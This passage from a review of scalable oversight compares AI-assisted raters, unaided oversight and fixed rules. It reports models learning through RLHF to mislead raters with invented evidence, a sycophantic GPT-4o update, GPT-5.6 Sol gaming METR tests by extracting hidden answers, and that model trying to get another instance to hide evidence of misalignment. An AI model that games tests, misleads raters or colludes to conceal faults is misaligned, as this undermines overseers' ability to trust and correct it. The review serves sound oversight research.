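In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a larger study, with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. Many of the questions resembled the work of overseeing an AI system, such as judging whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, or whether an agent's actions looked suspicious. Others were about facts, cultural knowledge, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

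Three raters answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions, with only the people right on 12.7% and only Sonnet right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

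People's mistakes were also more independent of a model's mistakes than a second model's were. The correlation between people's correctness and a model's was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than they were overall. Keeping a person in the loop may therefore be useful even after the model becomes more accurate than they are.

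However, the researchers chose questions that left room for improvement. They excluded tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in screening, and they dropped several otherwise suitable tasks because models were already nearly perfect at them, so the 12.7% applies to tasks that are still hard for models.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help:

- Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a reason for each, in random order and without saying which it thought likeliest.
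- Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. It then combined the answers for the rater to review.

In the second method, the model decides how to divide the task, whereas in iterated amplification the person does. The method also left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

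With Sonnet's candidates, people were right on 61.7% of the questions, slightly less than without help and 3.6 points less than Sonnet alone. With Gemini's subtasks, they were right on 64.5%, slightly more than without help and about a point more than Gemini alone. But both kinds of help made people much worse at correcting the model. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions Gemini got wrong.

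The definitions in the paper show how both things can happen at once. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right. Let q₁ be people's accuracy on those questions, and q₀ their accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Then

people's overall accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀.

Gemini's a is 63.4%. With its help, q₁ rose by 11.5 points and q₀ fell by 14.4. The change in overall accuracy was therefore

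0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 ≈ 7.3 − 5.3 = +2.0 points.

The drop was larger than the rise, but it applied to fewer questions. The next table converts the percentages into results per 1,000 questions.

| Result | People without help | People with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini both right | 493 | 565 |
| Only people right (a possible correction) | 132 | 80 |
| Only Gemini right (a possible mistaken override) | 141 | 69 |
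| Both wrong | 234 | 286 |
| **People right in total** | **625** | **645** |
| **At least one right** | **766** | **714** |

People with help scored higher because they overruled Gemini less often when it was right. Per 1,000 questions, they wrongly overruled it 72 fewer times, but they also corrected its mistakes 52 fewer times. That left 52 more questions on which both the person and Gemini were wrong, so no method of choosing between their answers could recover the right one.

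This trade becomes more tempting as models improve. If the model is right 90% of the time, a rater who copies every answer is also right 90% of the time but corrects none of the model's errors. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of assisted raters could see it rise every round while the raters stopped contributing anything themselves.

In one deception question, for example, a trading agent had bought shares after insider tips. It mentioned the tips in its report to its manager but claimed that it had not acted on them directly. The correct label was "not deceptive", because the agent had disclosed the tips' role, and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet gave two candidate answers: "yes, deceptive", on the grounds that the agent was obscuring its real reason, and "no", on the grounds that it had partly disclosed that reason. All three raters who saw these candidates chose "yes",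 Sonnet's preferred answer, though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

Hiding the ranking was meant to prevent this, but on the deception questions, when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and a correct one was on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time. Sonnet's explanation for its top-ranked candidate may have revealed its preference by being more convincing than the others.

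On the household robot tasks, AI assistance made people more likely to miss the danger in one set of detailed, unsafe plans. Their accuracy on those plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. But both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

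These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that raters were assigned at random. But if the assisted raters had been less able, they should also have done worse on the questions the models got right, and they did better on those. This pattern is better explained by raters following the models than by a difference in ability.

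Other features of the design limit what the study can show about particular kinds of help. Each method used only one model, so the results can't show whether the candidates or Sonnet caused the difference. The models could search the web when they answered the factual and cultural questions on their own, but not when they assisted people. This may help explain why accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's candidates. The raters were all members of the public doing online work, and trained overseers might be better at resisting bad advice.

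### Choosing between the person and the model

If AI help makes people repeat the model's mistakes, developers could instead collect the person's and the model's answers independently and have a program choose between them. This would still count as amplification if the chosen answers were better than the model's own, because the next model could learn from them. Even a program that always chose correctly would improve on the more accurate source only in cases where the other source alone was right. For unassisted people and Sonnet, that limits the gain to 12.7 percentage points.

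Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they used whichever rule did best on the test questions for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better single source. Some combinations did help. Across all the test questions, always taking the answer from whichever of Sonnet and the unassisted raters was more consistent gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This 0.9-point gain is a small part of what perfect choices would have added.

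The programs failed because confidence does not reliably predict who is right. When we compare a question Sonnet got right with one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. Some of the most important errors showed no sign of doubt. On 39 questions about unsafe robot tasks that people had answered correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a rule that trusted consistency never used the people's answers on those questions.

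Rules that sent more questions to people kept more of these corrections but also replaced more correct answers with wrong ones. One rule fitted to Gemini's results avoided this by always using Gemini's answer.

The fact-checking study got better results because its model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less steeply than the model's on hard sentences. Both would have to stay true as the model improved for the method to keep working. On deception, Xu and colleagues found that every confidence measure they tried was no better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This failure matters because a deceptive system is one of the main things an overseer has to catch.

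Jain and colleagues think people will always be the better judges of some questions, because people are by definition more accurate about their own preferences. This argument doesn't extend to judging whether a plan would achieve what a person wants.

### How many rounds the studies cover

Nearly all the studies cover only half a round, with one amplification step and no distillation.

| Study | Steps of help tested | Retraining on the assisted judgements |
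|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | One | None |
| Bowman and colleagues | One | None |
| Michael and colleagues | One, with people as the debaters | None |
| Claude 2 debates | Several | Debaters and judge trained in turn, but no human judge |
| CriticGPT | One | None |
| Jain and colleagues | One, repeated as raters gained practice | None |
| Xu and colleagues | One | None |
| Shi and colleagues | One | None |

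The review of 106 studies likewise compares people with and without AI help, and doesn't test what happens when a model learns from the result. Estimates for chains of models overseeing stronger models don't measure this either, since they involve no human judge. Studying a single step also can't show lasting changes in how a person judges.

The Gemini figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of the missing distillation step. Gemini made 366 errors per 1,000 questions. A new model that copied the assisted people's answers perfectly would repeat 286 of those errors, correct the other 80 and make 69 new ones, for a total of 355. That would make it 1.1 percentage points more accurate than Gemini. If distillation lost more than 1.1 points, the new model would be less accurate than Gemini.

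A model trained to copy the unassisted people would remove more of Gemini's errors (132 instead of 80) but add 141 new ones, making it slightly worse than Gemini. Assistance therefore makes the first round look better but leaves more of the original errors in place. In the second round, people's ability to find those errors would depend on the new assistant, which would have learned from the answers that missed them.

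## Comparison with unaided oversight and direct specification

Studies of assisted judges give amplification modest support at best, but developers who reject it still need a training signal. They can use unaided oversight, in which people judge without AI help, or direct specification, in which developers write down the objective and a program applies it. Both are simpler than amplification, but both can fail in ways that supporters of amplification hope to prevent.

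### Choosing between two transit designs

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues work through the example of a city that wants an AI system to choose between two designs for its public transit system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that design A costs $100 million more to build than design B but saves $5 million a year in maintenance for 40 years. The designs also follow different routes, so some passengers would do better under A and others under B.

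Even the money involves a value judgement. The savings from A add up to $200 million, twice the extra cost, but most people would rather have a dollar now than a dollar in 40 years. If future savings lose value at a rate r per year, the savings are worth

5 × (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁴⁰) / r

million dollars today. At 3% that is $116 million, so A is the better buy. At 5% it is $86 million, so B is. The answer changes at a rate just under 4%. Christiano and colleagues divide the choice of rate into further questions about the interest on the city's debt, the return on other uses of the money, and people's "intrinsic time preferences". The city can look up the interest rate and estimate the return, but it can't look up how much today's residents should care about passengers in 40 years.

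Under direct specification, the designers choose the rate before training starts. They write a formula, perhaps a weighted sum of journey time, cost and reliability, and a program uses it to score each design. The value judgements are in the rate and the weights, where anyone can read them. A model can exploit whatever the formula leaves out. For example, if journey time covers only the minutes people spend on a vehicle, a design with very few stops will score well, because the long walk to the nearest stop doesn't count. Someone also has to forecast how many people will use each line. If the model makes the forecasts, it can raise a design's score without improving the design.

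The designers could instead infer the weights from the city's past decisions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues object that this requires an accurate model of human thinking, including its limits. They add that past decisions can't be used to check the model, because nobody observes the true preferences behind them. A city that always picked the cheaper design may not have cared about comfort, or it may have been short of money.

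Under unaided oversight, people choose the better of two designs, and the model learns from their choices. Each rater applies some discount rate without stating it, and probably without having thought about it. Their choices mix value judgements with guesses about cost and ridership. A model can exploit anything raters can't check in the time they have, such as a confident forecast or a map that leaves out the worst-served districts.

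Under amplification, H divides the comparison into questions like these:

- Usefulness: Which routes and groups of users would each design serve well or badly? How many people would use it, and could it carry them? How often would it be late, and how would passengers get from the last stop to their door?
- Cost: What did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ? What will maintenance cost? How much disruption would construction cause, and what would the project do to the landscape?
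- Risks: What could go wrong with each design?

Copies of X answer the questions or divide them again, and H combines the answers. H has to make value judgements when combining things that have no common unit, such as ten minutes saved for commuters and a bus stop lost near a care home. H can keep these decisions and leave the search for comparable projects to X. But Christiano and colleagues expect X eventually to help combine the answers too, and X will then make some of the value judgements.

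A model can exploit the subanswers to mislead H. When H asks for comparable projects, X might pick ones that happened to finish on budget, which would favour the design that is more expensive to build. H could then add everything up correctly and still choose the wrong design. All the copies share the same weights, so a bias in one cost estimate may also be in the others, and H could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

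Christiano and colleagues point out that if there were an outside measure of how good a design is, nobody would need a person to break the question into parts. An AI system could search for whatever method best predicted that measure. Amplification is therefore worth the extra effort only on tasks without such a measure.

| | Unaided oversight | Direct specification | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
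| Source of the objective | People's verdicts on whole results | Rules or a formula written in advance | People's choices about how to split questions and combine answers |
| Ceiling on task difficulty | What a person can judge in the time available | What designers can define and measure | What a person and copies of the model can judge together |
| Typical failure | Results that look better than they are | Results that satisfy the rule but not its purpose | Errors that the person and the model share, or that nobody can find |
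| Cost | A person's time for every judgement | Cheap to run, but hard to write and repair | A person's time and many model calls for every judgement |
| Ease of inspection | Verdicts are easy to read, but the reasons for them are mostly missing | Rules are easy to read, but their effects are hard to foresee | Each step leaves a record, but the full record may be too long to read |

The last row covers only the training signal. All three methods produce a neural network, and reading the rules, verdicts or transcripts that trained it doesn't reveal what it learned.

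### The case for judging without help

Unaided oversight has few parts that can fail, since a person just sees a result and gives a verdict. Developers don't have to find a good way to divide questions, predict which subquestions will arise, or keep a feedback loop stable. If the trained model behaves badly, they can go back through the verdicts and look for the ones that caused the behavior.

An unaided judge also doesn't depend on the model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone corrected more of a model's mistakes than people who had its help.

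The main drawback of unaided oversight is that people can judge only what they have time to look at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too hard for an expert. In that case, unaided oversight would fail even on tasks that people understand.

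Bodkin and colleagues nevertheless want to keep one kind of unaided check. In their proposal, an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. They must deeply understand its design and how it works, and be familiar with its results. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, which nobody in the industry can do. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they fix the problem, and repeated failures suspend their unit's authority to release anything.

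Part of the motivation is evidence that assistance can erode understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left the developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. An audit could show when people were no longer able to provide a training signal, though it wouldn't provide one itself.

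### When raters approve wrong answers

If raters judge by how convincing an answer is, RLHF can teach a model to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters. They distinguished three rewards:

- R*, whether an output is really correct.
- R_human, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct.
- R_train, the automatic stand-in for human judgement that training uses.

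The concern is that a model trained on R_train will learn to raise R_human without raising R*.

The question-answering experiments used stories from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version of R_train was a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, R_train was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

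The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements. Raters had three minutes for an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF | Raters' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
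|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Answers, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Raters making less effort doesn't explain the result, because raters of answers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and raters of programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it.

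Before RLHF, the model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The model's programs also became harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. It was clearly laid out, and its mistake was easy to find.

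Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut them to roughly a tenth of that length before the model received them. Using GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, they found that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code didn't give the reward models the stories at all. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

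They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompt but restored the original flaws, so the language model received only shortened stories and the reward model received none. The language model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended partly on the older model or its prompt.

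The programming test had similar flaws. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on the length of programs may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that raters would do better with the corrected models.

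The raters did approve more wrong outputs, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. The flaws also suggest that the problem should arise when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check it, because sounding right is then the only way to earn more reward. Here, the way the code prepared the stories created these conditions, but they would be normal on tasks beyond human scale. Amplification tries to avoid them by giving the judge more information. The rerun is consistent with this idea but doesn't isolate the effect of informing the judge, because the model and the judge both got the full story.

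Two other papers provide evidence that doesn't depend on this experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test about marketplaces, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when preference data can bias a reward towards agreeing with users and so change a model's behaviour.

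The same fault has appeared in a public product. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on user feedback, which they consider importantly different from training on paid annotators' judgements.

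### The case for fixed rules

A written rule is public and fixed, and it gives everyone who applies it the same result. Flattery and fatigue don't affect it. Designers can test it on old cases before training begins, and outsiders can dispute it. For example, if the city publishes a 5% discount rate, residents can object that the rate favours design B. They would find it much harder to object to a rater's overall impression, or to one of a thousand small decisions in a delegation tree.

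The study by Wen and colleagues also contains evidence in favour of good rules. It used a rule to judge whether a program was correct: the program had to pass all of the benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. But the reward that produced the misleading programs was also a fixed rule, based on only two easy tests.

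More thorough tests don't remove the problem if a model can get at them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software.

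The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given, because the tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long |

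The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same attempts by the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

METR was measuring a finished model, but a training program that counted these attempts as successes would have rewarded the model for making them. Developers can forbid a trick once they know about it, and METR's written definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Someone still has to notice that the model used a trick and, if the task's instructions don't mention it, decide whether the task disallows it. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model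 cheats.

### Methods that mix the three

Recursive reward modelling starts with unaided oversight and then adds help from AI models. People first train models on tasks they can judge alone, such as estimating the cost of a tunnel. They then use those models to help them judge something harder, such as a whole transit line. They train a reward model on these judgements, use it to train a stronger system, and use that system to help judge still harder tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) groups this method with iterated amplification because both divide hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

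Recursive reward modelling trains the system to earn the assisted person's approval, whereas the 2018 experiments trained it to copy that person's answers. It therefore has the strengths and risks of any learned reward. If the helpers contribute nothing, the method is ordinary RLHF.

In Constitutional AI, developers instead write a list of principles, and a model uses them to assess answers, which reduces the need for human raters. Overman and Bayati describe it as showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement. It is cheap to run, and outsiders can read the principles if the developer publishes them. But a principle in ordinary language doesn't produce a score by itself, so training also depends on how the model interprets it.

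Suppose one principle is to prefer the transit design that treats residents fairly. Fairness could mean equal journey times, equal spending per person, or extra service for people without cars, and these may favour different designs. The developers could replace the principle with a more exact rule, such as that no district may lose more than 10% of its buses. A program can check that rule, but the rule would also block a plan to move a nearly empty route to a new hospital. If the developers add an exception for hospitals, someone will have to decide whether a dialysis clinic counts.

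Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long public documents that describe in ordinary language how each company's models should behave. Publishing them lets outsiders debate the wording, but it doesn't settle how to apply that wording to a new case. Developers can compare the model's interpretation with the verdicts of people who work without its help. When a case is too complicated for those people, developers could use amplification to divide the question of what a principle requires into smaller questions. The three methods are therefore partly complementary, and an amplified person can use a written principle as the standard for judging a case.

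### What laboratories do now

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes amplification central to Google DeepMind's plans. Its strategy begins with what the company calls amplified oversight, in which the AI system helps people oversee it and is then trained on the result. Ideally, the overseers would know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and would approve the output only if it deserved approval. This is meant to address flaws in the training signal, but a system could still learn the wrong goal from a good signal and pursue it in unfamiliar situations. The strategy therefore also includes monitoring and computer security to limit the harm a misaligned system could do.

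Fifteen months later, in July 2026, amplified oversight was still mainly a research project. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) covers nearly two years of work by Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. Most of the team's effort on amplified oversight was going into debate experiments that it had not yet published. The tools it reported in use were of other kinds, including probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, and systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. Shah and Farquhar also write that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production, so they would have had good reason to mention amplified oversight if it had been deployed.

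In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues made the broader claim that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols, such as debate and amplification, are methods for supervising systems that may be more capable than their overseers. The claim fits Google DeepMind's account of its own work, but they make it in passing, in a paper about audits, and don't describe a search of each laboratory's publications. For OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, the claim is a reasonable starting assumption but not an established fact.

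A lack of documents is also weak evidence, because laboratories disclose little about training. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which scores what the company discloses, Google states that its post-training data included human preferences. This answer scored 0 for disclosing how Google acquires data. Google doesn't say in it whether the people who gave those preferences had AI help, so an outsider could not tell from it whether Google used unaided or amplified oversight.

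The claim also depends on what counts as a protocol. DeepSeekMath-V2 had a judge that improved along with the model, but it was a specialised system for mathematics, and people had stopped labelling proofs by the last iterations. Constitutional AI uses a model's judgements in training, but it doesn't require a person to consult the model before each judgement. Neither is a clear example of people and copies of a model repeatedly working together to train a general-purpose system.

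Laboratories do use AI to find problems without turning every finding into a reward. The Google DeepMind strategy warns that training a system against its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. METR praises OpenAI for a similar restraint, because the company doesn't train its models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. METR also credits OpenAI's monitoring of models inside the company with uncovering several incidents. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

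People at the AI laboratories already rely on AI to understand what AI has produced, without following any particular protocol. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that there was "no choice but to ask another astra" (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) to read what the first had produced.

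People are using current models to help build the next ones, which resembles the loop in iterated amplification. But asking a second copy of a model to check the first assumes that the second will report what it finds. METR writes that the incidents OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. The person in charge may also miss such problems. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, under the definition Anthropic used, a person has to supervise, correct and approve such work, but doesn't have to understand it.
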